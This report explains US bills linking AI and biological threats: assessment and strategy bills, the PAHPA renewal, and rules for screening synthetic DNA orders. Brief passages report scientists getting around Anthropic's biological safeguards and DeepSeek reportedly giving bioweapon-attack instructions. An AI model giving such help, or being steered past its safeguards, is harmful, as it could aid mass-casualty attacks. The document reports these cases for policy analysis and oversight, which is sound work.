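# US congressional bills on artificial intelligence and biosecurity since 2023

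## What the bills try to govern, and how a bill moves through Congress

Since July 2023, members of the United States Congress have introduced bills that address artificial intelligence (AI) and biological threats together. Some would order federal agencies to study whether AI makes a biological attack easier, or to plan for such an attack. Others would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they are making and for whom. A few broader AI bills would require developers to test their models for dangers that include biological weapons. In this report, an "AI-bio bill" is any bill that links AI and biological threats, either in its text or in its sponsors' stated reasons for it.

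### How AI bears on biological risk

The debate concerns two kinds of software. Chatbots, and AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, work mostly in text. They can explain a laboratory method, suggest materials or help a user work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genetic instructions, and a sequence is the order of the chemical units (nucleotides) in them. A researcher can design a sequence on a computer and pay a company to build the molecule.

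Chatbots raise concerns about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI for a task, here one that could cause biological harm, while design tools raise concerns about novelty. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a brief from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office, cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening software would miss. The brief also cautions that a design is only a prediction until someone builds the molecule and tests it, and that many designs may not work. But *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in the Hindustan Times, describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. Those viruses infect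 bacteria, and the work may lead to new treatments.

The largest public experiment on uplift gives some reassurance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was given a protocol or told which materials to choose. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

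With only nine successes, the result rules out little. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit from AI or a large handicap. The more detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The researchers also fitted a pooled model after the fact, which estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, again with a wide interval.

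What a legislator should conclude depends partly on why the models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, a feel for the work that no text conveys, and participants in both groups rated YouTube above any chatbot. But the models also made mistakes, often proposing wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task. The biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts and, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, found that bad advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. Better models can reduce bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skill. The models in the trial were well over a year old by the end of 2026, and Hong and colleagues call for more tests in physical laboratories as models and their users improve.

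The evidence on design tools is less comforting, but also limited. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, tested whether the software that DNA companies use could recognize proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them. Thousands of the redesigned versions went undetected. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be harmful. They also worked with the software's makers on a fix, which was released before the paper. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the updated software flagged all but 3% of the sequences in a second round. The gap was therefore mostly fixable, but the software will need continued updates.

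### Two points of control

A law can regulate the AI model or the DNA order. It can regulate the model by requiring its developer to test it for dangerous abilities before release, build in refusals, or restrict who may use it. Developers already do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 for assessing risks that include biological ones, and Anthropic proposed in June that governments require the leading developers to test their models, publish the findings and answer to an agency. Such safeguards can fail. The Congressional Research Service notes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described working scientists getting around its biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

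A bill that acts on the order puts duties on the provider, the company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA. The main duty is synthesis screening, which means checking orders and the customers who place them before the material is made or shipped. Screening works the same way whether the idea for the order came from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook, so an AI-bio bill can require it without regulating any AI.

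*Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, describes gene synthesis screening as unlikely to stop a sophisticated state or group, which could make the material without ordering it. The staff expected screening to work best against accidental orders and unskilled attackers, and warned that a rule in the United States alone might send customers to countries without one.

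Experts disagree about the value of screening requirements. Epstein and colleagues report that some regard them as largely performative, because the oversight that comes with federal grants already keeps research laboratories safe. Others value screening because a common standard of care protects a company from liability if a customer misuses its product. Those who fear a pandemic engineered with AI's help want strict screening everywhere. The disagreement is about who could misuse the technology, and there is still little evidence about what a novice with a good chatbot could do.

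### What happens to a DNA order

When a researcher sends a sequence to a provider, the provider's or a contractor's software compares it with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The software usually checks the proteins that the DNA would encode as well as the DNA itself. Under the protocol that the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, adopted in 2009, a human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it.

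The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology found no general agreement on what belongs in the database beyond sequences known to code for certain pathogens. A longer list catches more dangerous orders but also flags more harmless ones, and every false alarm takes up an expert's time. Synthetic DNA keeps getting cheaper, and companies and others told the health department in 2020 that screening therefore makes up a growing share of an order's cost. A bill's definition of a sequence of concern thus largely determines how much its screening rules would cost.

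Customer verification means confirming who a buyer is and that the purchase has a legitimate purpose. For an ordinary order, the provider mostly needs to identify the buyer and look for warning signs, such as an unusual payment method or a stated use that does not fit the buyer's job. When an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider should ask for more information, including the intended use and evidence that the buyer does genuine research.

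If the provider then approves the order, it makes the material and ships it. If doubts remain, it can refuse the order and alert the authorities, in practice the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). When the commission's staff described this process in April 2024, no law required providers to act on a suspicious order. Reporting customers is also awkward, because they expect a provider to keep their designs confidential.

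The provider keeps a record whatever it decides. The industry protocol calls for keeping it for eight years, as did federal guidance in 2010. The government based that number on the time limit for prosecuting people who possess biological agents without a peaceful justification, so that the records would still exist if an investigation started late.

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so after the sale the company has no more orders to inspect. The checks therefore have to happen when the machine is sold and inside the machine itself. The health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) recommends in its guidance on synthetic nucleic acid screening that manufacturers verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them.

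Someone also has to verify that providers do their checks properly. A law can let providers declare their own compliance, or it can require conformity assessment, which means outside testing or auditing of whether a company meets a standard. Self-declaration is inexpensive but provides weak evidence of compliance. Outside testing needs an agency with enough staff and money, and an agreed set of test sequences.

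### The law in November 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice and remains voluntary for most buyers. In its brief of 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service finds no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from those in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. As of that date, Congress had also not enacted a law giving any agency broad authority to regulate AI, in biology or in general.

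Some narrower laws do apply to DNA orders. The genomes of certain listed viruses are themselves select agents, so a provider that sends one to an unauthorized buyer breaks the law, even though no law requires it to screen orders. Export controls cover some genetic material sent abroad. In 2004, Congress also made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make the smallpox virus without authorization. That statute shows how hard these definitions are to write. It covered any virus containing at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used as the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that filling a routine order might abet a serious felony. A federal advisory board recommended repealing the statute two years later.

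The most recent executive policy, a White House document of 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A provider that sells only to private customers can therefore still skip the checks and undercut competitors that pay for them. A later administration can also revise the policy. Only an act of Congress can bind the whole market and the next president.

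### From introduction to signature

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. It gets a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. No single committee handles AI-bio bills, so the drafter's choice of agency can determine which chair and staff deal with a bill and which other bills it waits behind. A bill that gives work to the health department normally goes to the health committee in the Senate and the Energy and Commerce Committee in the House, while one built around NIST goes to the commerce committee in the Senate and the science committee in the House.

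Most bills stop in committee. A committee has no duty to act, and in recent Congresses only a few percent of bills have become law. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote. A vote to report the bill sends it to the full chamber, but it may not get a vote there because the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor.

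In the House, a bill with wide support can pass under suspension of the rules. Members debate it for at most 40 minutes and cannot offer amendments from the floor, and it needs two-thirds of those voting. This route suits modest bills that order a study or a plan. A contested bill needs a special rule setting the terms of debate and then a simple majority. The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. When senators object, ending debate generally takes 60 votes out of 100, more than either party usually has. It also takes days of floor time, which leaders rarely give to a small bill.

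Both chambers must pass the same text. To save time, sponsors often introduce companion bills, which are identical or nearly identical versions, in the House and the Senate together. Companions let two committees work in parallel and show support in both chambers. If each chamber passes its own version, one of the bills still has to pass the other chamber, and if the texts differ, negotiators must settle on a common version for both to approve. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A signed law may permit spending without providing the money. If it tells an agency to run a testing program, for example, the money usually has to come from a separate appropriations act.

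Because the full route is so slow, sponsors try to attach their text to a larger bill. One option is a must-pass bill, which Congress is under strong pressure to enact. Examples are the annual defense policy act, which has become law every year for more than six decades, and the bills that fund the government. Another option is a reauthorization, which renews programs whose legal authority has an end date, although Congress sometimes lets that date pass without acting. Sponsors may add their text in committee, as a floor amendment, or during the final negotiations between the chambers. They can also lose it at any of these points, often without a recorded vote on the provision. A bill's status can therefore be misleading, because the bill may expire in committee while most of its wording becomes law as part of another bill.

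A bill that has not completed every step to becoming law expires when its two-year Congress ends, even if one chamber has passed it by a huge margin. The 118th Congress ran from 3 January 2023 to 3 January 2025, the 119th ends on 3 January 2027, and the 120th ends on 3 January 2029. To continue, a sponsor must reintroduce the text under a new number and win votes in committees whose members and chairs may have changed. If the sponsor has left Congress, another member must take over the bill. In November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was already planning around this deadline. It urged the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, the DNA screening bills then before the Senate and House, to merge them, and aimed for enactment early in the 120th Congress.

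## The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act and its companion strategy bill

Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, announced two of the earliest bills on AI and biosecurity on 18 July 2023. The first would have required ASPR to assess whether AI can help people make biological or chemical weapons, and the second would have required the health secretary to write a strategy for dealing with such misuse. Neither would have put duties on companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a Congressional Research Service report (Kuiken, 2023), lists these two bills and the House version of the first as the ones, out of numerous AI bills introduced in that Congress, that focused on AI and biological threats.

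Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led the House version with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP* (2022) reports that in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, she urged the national security adviser and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to address the biosecurity risks of AI that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The 2023 bill would have made addressing those risks a legal duty.

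### What ASPR would have to assess

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (S. 2399, 2023) would add a subsection (h) to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which covers the work of the assistant secretary who leads ASPR. Under the subsection's one mandatory sentence, ASPR "shall conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" to address whether advances in AI can be used to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons. This covers both intentional and unintentional development, so an accident in a legitimate laboratory would count.

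The Risk Assessment Act gives two examples of the AI that ASPR should assess: open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, and large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Biological design tools are not among them. ASPR could still have studied these tools, because the two types are only examples, but the bill would not have required it to.

The drafting is also awkward, because it is unclear what an initiative "to address whether" a technology is dangerous would involve. The phrase could require ASPR to act on any danger it found or, more narrowly, only to keep investigating.

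After the mandatory sentence, the bill lists two things that ASPR's work "may include". The first is regular monitoring of and research into global biological catastrophic risks, which the bill describes as sudden, extraordinary loss of life together with lasting damage to governments, economies or global security. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that endorsed the bill, had used a similar term from the biosecurity field, "global catastrophic biological risks", earlier that month in *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023), a comment to the White House. The second is a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, a plan that coordinates how federal, state and local bodies respond to health emergencies.

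Because that summary is optional, ASPR could have complied with the law without telling Congress anything. Several descriptions of the bill make it sound stricter. The press release *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from Senator Ted Budd's office, says that ASPR would "report to Congress", and the law firm Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) says that ASPR would issue a report. The Congressional Research Service's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), is closer to the text and presents the health security strategy only as an example of what ASPR might do. The bill also sets no date for a first assessment and no interval between later ones.

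The bill authorizes no money, so ASPR would have had to pay for the work from its existing budget. It would not have required AI developers to give ASPR their models, test results or any other information, leaving the agency dependent on published research and voluntary help. It contains no penalties, and no finding would have triggered a restriction on anyone. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, classifies the bill as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

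### Two drafts and a wrong number

The two senators posted slightly different drafts of the act on their websites. Markey's draft matches S. 2399 as introduced, while Budd's matches the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Budd's draft and the House bill have a grammatical error in the long title ("To require the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response shall conduct") and use the section heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks". The Senate bill corrects the error, and its heading mentions AI and omits the word "regular". The operative words are the same in every version, so these differences would not have changed what ASPR had to do.

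The long titles of all the versions refer to threats from AI "or other emerging technology fields", but the text that would become law deals only with AI.

The House bill, which orders a study, is numbered H.R. 4704 in its printed text. Akin's notice mistakenly gives H.R. 4702, the number of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023). That bill, which Eshoo also led and which was introduced the same day, regulates companies through DNA screening.

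### The strategy bill

Budd is the lead sponsor of the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (S. 2346, 2023), the firmer of the two bills. It would give the health secretary 180 days from enactment to send Congress a strategy for addressing AI misuse that threatens national health security. The secretary would first have to consult AI experts and developers of medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines for emergencies.

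The bill would require the secretary's strategy to set out the department's duties and goals, with metrics for measuring success, and to identify gaps in public health capabilities and ways to close them. The strategy would also have to include plans to reduce two risks, the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, and the secretary could add others. The bill does not list chemical weapons, although Budd's office described the strategy as dealing particularly with "biological or chemical weapons".

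A final provision would amend section 2811 so that the assistant secretary's job of coordinating emergency responses includes those in the new strategy, which would give the strategy some connection to operations. But the bill provides no money to close the gaps the secretary identifies, and it does not require the secretary to update the strategy. The secretary would have to share the strategy with the health committees in a way that does not compromise national security, so the public might see little of it.

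Neither bill refers to the other, and their timing does not fit together well. If Congress had passed both on the same day, the secretary would have owed a strategy within six months, while ASPR could have taken years to assess the threat that the strategy was meant to address. Much of the preparation for an engineered outbreak, such as detecting it early and producing vaccines quickly, is useful whether or not AI helped cause it, so planning for it would not have had to wait for the assessment. But the secretary would have had to decide which AI-specific measures to fund without the first bill's assessment.

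### The sponsors' evidence and the endorsers' reasons

Budd's office cited two studies. One, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, concerned chemical weapons. The press release dates it to 2019, but it appears to be the 2022 paper Kuiken describes, in which researchers retrained an AI drug-development model to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidates that met the researchers' thresholds, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. In the other study, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that chatbots, in the release's words, "can help people without laboratory training" develop viruses with pandemic potential.

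This was little evidence, and only the students' work dealt with biology, but it was enough to justify a closer look, which is all the bills proposed. In a 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tested much more directly what novices can do with a chatbot, and they found no clear advantage from using one.

The Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed the Risk Assessment Act. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) published statements from two of them. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists argued that threats often come from unexpected directions and that the government should identify them early. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress said the bill would make the country more resilient to engineered, accidental and natural biological threats, a broader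 benefit than the one described in the bill's text.

*Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is the most informative statement about what a study was for. In it, the center's director, Tom Inglesby, called the Risk Assessment Act an important tool for identifying new risks. The center also backed the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would require companies to screen their orders, partly so that those already paying for screening would no longer be at a disadvantage. The center evidently did not think Congress needed to wait for ASPR's findings on AI before regulating DNA sales.

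The sponsors also backed bills on gene synthesis. Markey led the Senate version of the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and Budd joined John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, on a milder screening measure. In *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act*, Hickenlooper and Budd (2023) presented their measure as a response to federal guidance that had not changed since 2010.

### Referral, expiry and a partial return

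None of the bills got beyond referral to a committee.

| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsors | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2399, Risk Assessment Act | 19 July 2023 | Markey, Budd | Referral to the Senate health committee, 19 July 2023 |
| H.R. 4704, House version | 18 July 2023 | Eshoo, Crenshaw | Referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee, 21 July 2023 |
| S. 2346, strategy bill | 18 July 2023 | Budd, Markey | Referral to the Senate health committee, 18 July 2023 |
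| S. 501, strategy bill | 10 February 2025 | Budd, Markey | Referral to the Senate health committee, 10 February 2025 (status in June 2026) |

The bill tracker Congress Docket shows no markup or vote for the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), the House version or the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023). All three bills expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025.

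In July 2023 the committees were also working on a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the main federal law on preparing for health emergencies. Some of the AI language went into that larger effort, so the silence does not show that the committees disliked the idea. A sponsor with a chance of getting his text into a renewal has little reason to press for a separate vote. The endorsers also looked to the renewal. That November, in a letter from the Institute for Progress titled *Using PAHPA to Address Biosecurity Threats*, D'Souza (2023) urged the committees' leaders to make sure that the renewal dealt with biosecurity as well as public health.

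LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) lists three cosponsors of the House bill besides Crenshaw: the Democrats David Trone and Dean Phillips and the Republican Marcus Molinaro. Eshoo, Trone and Phillips did not run for the House again in 2024, and Molinaro lost his seat. Only Crenshaw returned for the 119th Congress.

Budd and Markey reintroduced the strategy bill as the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), now S. 501. The Senate dates the bill 10 February 2025, a day before Markey's office announced it. A draft on Budd's website lists only Budd as a sponsor, but Markey was a cosponsor when the bill reached the Senate. The provisions are the same as in 2023, including the 180-day deadline and the two named risks.

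Only the sponsors' case for the bill had changed, and not by much. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025) repeats the two studies, including the apparently wrong date for the first, and adds a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese AI app DeepSeek had given instructions for a bioweapon attack. Markey also called for federal investment in research alongside the bill, which provides none.

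S. 501 has made no more progress than its predecessor. LegiPlex's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) lists no House companion, and Legilist's page of the same title (2025) still listed the committee referral as the latest action in June 2026. The bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

The Risk Assessment Act does not seem to have been reintroduced. The senators' 2025 announcement did not mention it, and a Legilist page from May 2026 that groups related bills from both Congresses includes S. 501 but no new version of the Risk Assessment Act. Party control may be part of the reason, since Republicans won the Senate majority in the 2024 elections, which made Budd's bill a more natural choice than one Markey had led. The strategy bill was also better on its merits, because it at least guaranteed that Congress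 would receive something.

### The argument over study-only bills

A bill that orders a study is easy to support because it costs little and does not force members to choose between AI companies and their critics. It also suits a subject on which the facts are in dispute, because lawmakers who later want to regulate can cite an official finding. Kuiken's report lists questions that were still open in 2023, including whether Congress should regulate AI in biology broadly or case by case, whether existing biosafety oversight was sufficient, and which agency should have authority.

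The bills drew support from members of both parties, but neither received a committee vote in either chamber, even though they imposed no cost on industry and had no organized opposition on record. Inexpensive, low-stakes bills are easy to sponsor, but they still compete for committee time, and leaders have little reason to hurry when a delay harms no one.

The argument about building a record has held up better. More than three years later, experts still disagree about how much AI helps a would-be attacker. An agency with a standing duty and an adequate budget might have commissioned laboratory trials like that of Hong and colleagues earlier, and repeated them as models improved. But the Risk Assessment Act would have given ASPR only the duty. Without money or access to developers' models, ASPR could have done little more than review published research.

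The objection that study-only bills delay action does not fit these sponsors well. Critics can argue that such bills let legislators claim to be dealing with a danger while postponing any decision that costs someone money, but Markey and Budd were promoting screening legislation in the same week. Markey and Crenshaw also both signed an April 2024 letter pressing the White House to issue its screening framework for synthetic DNA. Akin summarized the letter in *Bicameral Letter Issued to OSTP Director on Establishing Biosecurity Guardrails* (2024). In the announcement of that letter, *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, Markey promised to keep working to pass the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. Congress passed neither the studies nor the screening rules, so there is no sign that the studies delayed the rules.

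Even if the bills had passed, delay could have been a problem. Had S. 2346 become law on the day it was introduced, the secretary's strategy would have been due in mid-January 2024, a year before the release of the DeepSeek app, which the sponsors later cited as a reason for the strategy. The bill did not require the secretary to revise the strategy, so Congress would have needed another law to get a current one. To be useful, a study of a technology that changes this quickly has to be repeated on a fixed schedule, and neither bill required that.

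The objection that the bills duplicated executive work looked strong within months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The department published a report in 2024. The order covered much the same question as S. 2399 but, unlike the bill, set a deadline. Supporters of the bill adjusted to the order. Inglesby advised Congress to build on it when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate health committee on 8 November 2023.

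President Trump then rescinded Biden's order, as the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff noted in a 2026 inquiry about AI and bioterrorism. A duty in the Public Health Service Act, by contrast, would have stayed in force until Congress repealed it. This is the best argument for having passed the Risk Assessment Act, but an uninterested administration could have met the act's terms with a brief internal assessment and published nothing. To outlast a change of president in practice, a study law needs a due date, a named recipient, and a requirement to repeat the work, and the strategy bill had only the first two.

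It is also unclear whether ASPR was the right agency, since it handles health emergencies and the hard part of the assessment is measuring what AI models can do. In written testimony to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in December 2025, Pannu (2025) recommended a different agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the part of NIST that tests AI models. She asked Congress to let CAISI define the narrow set of biological AI models that pose risks to society, and to fund it to track chatbots, agents and laboratory robots through benchmarks and evaluations. She also recommended a law on gene synthesis, so like the endorsers of 2023, she wanted assessment and regulation together.

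Proposals to study the risks have continued beyond these two bills. In its November 2026 brief, the Congressional Research Service did not list S. 501 among its examples of legislation on AI and biology, but it did cite S. 4363, which would have the next federal biodefense threat assessment examine the risks of engineering biology and ways to modernize the government's biosecurity programs.

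## AI provisions in the renewal of the pandemic preparedness law

The Senate health committee never voted on the assessment bill that Markey and Budd announced on 18 July 2023. But on 20 July, it approved an AI study as part of a much larger bill to renew the pandemic preparedness law (PAHPA). The study's chances depended on whether Congress could agree on the rest of that bill, most of which was unrelated to AI.

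### What PAHPA authorizes

Congress passed PAHPA in 2006. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a blog post for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, traces the law to weaknesses that the attacks and Hurricane Katrina exposed. In the first hours after the attacks, some federal medical teams waited at staging areas while officials decided where to send them. PAHPA combined several earlier reforms into one framework and created the post of the assistant secretary who leads ASPR. It also established the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, according to Reiling (2026) of the Global Health Technologies Coalition.

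Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy, 2026) lists what it now covers, including the Strategic National Stockpile, the National Disaster Medical System, work on infectious diseases and biological threats, and protection for children, older people and people with disabilities. Two of the law's grant programs pay for a large share of state and local preparedness. ASPR runs one for hospitals, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the other for health departments.

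Many of the law's provisions have end dates, which is why it needs renewing. Some of the dates apply to funding, such as the CDC program's authorization of $685 million a year through fiscal year 2023. Others apply to legal powers, such as the power to temporarily reassign state and local staff during a public health emergency. The existing authorities were due to expire on 30 September 2023.

The timing was good for the sponsors of the 2023 AI-bio bills. The same committees handled PAHPA and the assessment bill, and the deadline meant they would be working on preparedness that summer regardless of their interest in AI. Past renewals had a reputation for passing, and GHTC (2026), Reiling's coalition, still calls them "must-pass". The sponsors were also well placed. Markey sat on the Senate health committee, and Budd won an amendment there on the stockpile's reporting requirements.

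### The AI study in the Senate bill

Democratic caucus members Bob Casey and Bernie Sanders and Republicans Mitt Romney and Bill Cassidy introduced the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), S. 2333, on 18 July 2023. The bill as introduced included a section on AI threats to health security (section 407). The Senate formally received the stand-alone assessment bill the next day. On 20 July, the Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2023) announced that the version the committee had just approved included the study and that the language drew on the assessment bill.

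The committee had substantially changed the idea. Section 407 as introduced would have given the health secretary 45 days from enactment to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, an independent body that advises the government. The academies would have studied the weaknesses in health security that the "current or prospective use or misuse" of AI might create. Like the assessment bill, the section singled out open-source models and large language models.

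The section would also have required the academies to assess how AI affects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including how it could help protect against them. They would have had to describe which federal offices were responsible for finding and reducing the risks, summarize the work already under way, identify gaps, and recommend improvements. Their report would have been due to the health committees of both chambers within two years of the contract. A year after that, the health secretary would have had to tell the same committees what the department had done about the risks.

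Section 407 was a better study provision than Markey and Budd's assessment bill because it named recipients, set a deadline and required a response, none of which the assessment bill did. It also gave the work to a body outside the department, which was more likely to be frank about the department's gaps. It was less like the senators' strategy bill, since it called for the secretary to account for past actions but did not require a plan.

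The section still had two weaknesses. It would have given the academies no right to see developers' models or test results. It also authorized no money, although S. 2333 set aside $3 million for another National Academies study, on alternative ways to reward drug development.

The schedule was also slow. If Congress had met its own deadline and the department had signed a contract by mid-November 2023, the academies' report would have been due in November 2025 and the department's response in November 2026. The report would have covered the AI models of 2024 and 2025, and Section 407 required no later study.

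### Gene synthesis in the Senate bill

Section 405 of S. 2333 would have given the health secretary a year to update the department's 2010 screening guidance for providers of synthetic DNA. The new guidance would have had to make recommendations on dangerous sequences, customer verification, screening software, record keeping, and safeguards in the machines that make DNA. It would have covered RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as the double-stranded DNA covered in 2010, above a minimum length chosen by the secretary.

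The secretary would also have had to keep and regularly update a list of sequences of concern, take suggestions for it through a public docket, survey the companies and equipment on the market, and give technical assistance to providers that asked for it. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the bill, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, describes the aim as improved screening of orders.

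But section 405 would not have required any company to screen. According to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey, it drew on the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required providers to screen and federally funded buyers to use compliant suppliers. The committee dropped both requirements. In a letter of 29 March 2023, the Institute for Progress, or IFP (2023), had recommended that the committee require ASPR to oversee gene synthesis providers and their customers.

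Section 401 could have had a greater legal effect on DNA orders than section 405, although it mentions neither AI nor DNA providers. It would have expanded the Federal Select Agent Program, whose rules are enforceable, to cover variants and synthetic versions of the pathogens and toxins on its list. The program would have covered any agent or toxin "synthetically derived with virulence or toxicity characteristics" of a listed one, and any nucleic acid that encodes components contributing to a listed agent's ability to cause disease, spread or poison.

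That language defined danger partly by what a molecule does, so it could have covered AI-redesigned toxins that sequence matching misses. But providers often could not have applied the test, because nobody can reliably tell from a sequence alone whether a new design is toxic. The wording was also very broad. Genes that contribute to disease in a listed pathogen can have close relatives in harmless organisms, and the bill addressed this only by letting the secretary exempt items that did not meet the program's usual criteria.

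Section 403 would have directed the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to propose a single framework for overseeing risky biological research. The board could also have considered research that receives no federal funding.

### The House bills and the disputes over medicines

The House Energy and Commerce Committee split the renewal into two bills, H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421, and approved both on 19 July 2023. The biotechnology trade group BIO reported that the House committee voted along party lines, while the Senate committee's approval the next day was bipartisan.

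The trade publication PharmaVoice called the House text "bare-bones" when it came out of subcommittee. Neither PharmaVoice nor BIO mentions an AI or gene synthesis provision in it. D'Souza, who compared the Senate bill and H.R. 4421 for the committees' leaders that November, mentioned gene synthesis only when discussing section 405 of the Senate bill. Her letter also urged the chambers to agree on provisions that appeared in only one bill. This suggests that the House had no equivalent of section 405, though accounts focused on the larger disputes could have omitted a small AI study.

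Those disputes were mostly about medicines. Sanders, who chaired the Senate committee, wanted companies that developed drugs with federal money to sell them in the United States at the lowest price charged in any G7 country. Republicans and the drug industry objected, and BIO argued that the rule would end public-private partnerships. The senators settled on the $3 million study of alternative rewards for drug development. Cassidy, the committee's senior Republican, had sought an extra voucher for companies with approved countermeasures, which would have sped up the government's review of another of their products. He accepted a plain extension of the existing program instead.

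The House committee did not reach compromises of this kind. Democrats proposed amendments requiring drug makers to report in detail on possible shortages, and Republicans rejected them as cumbersome. PharmaVoice reported that Republicans had also refused to include provisions on the Food and Drug Administration, considering them unrelated to preparedness. The Senate bill had a title on drug shortages, so the chambers disagreed about the bill's scope as well as its details. Both bills left out a subscription scheme for new antibiotics that more than 200 organizations supported and that would have cost about $6 billion.

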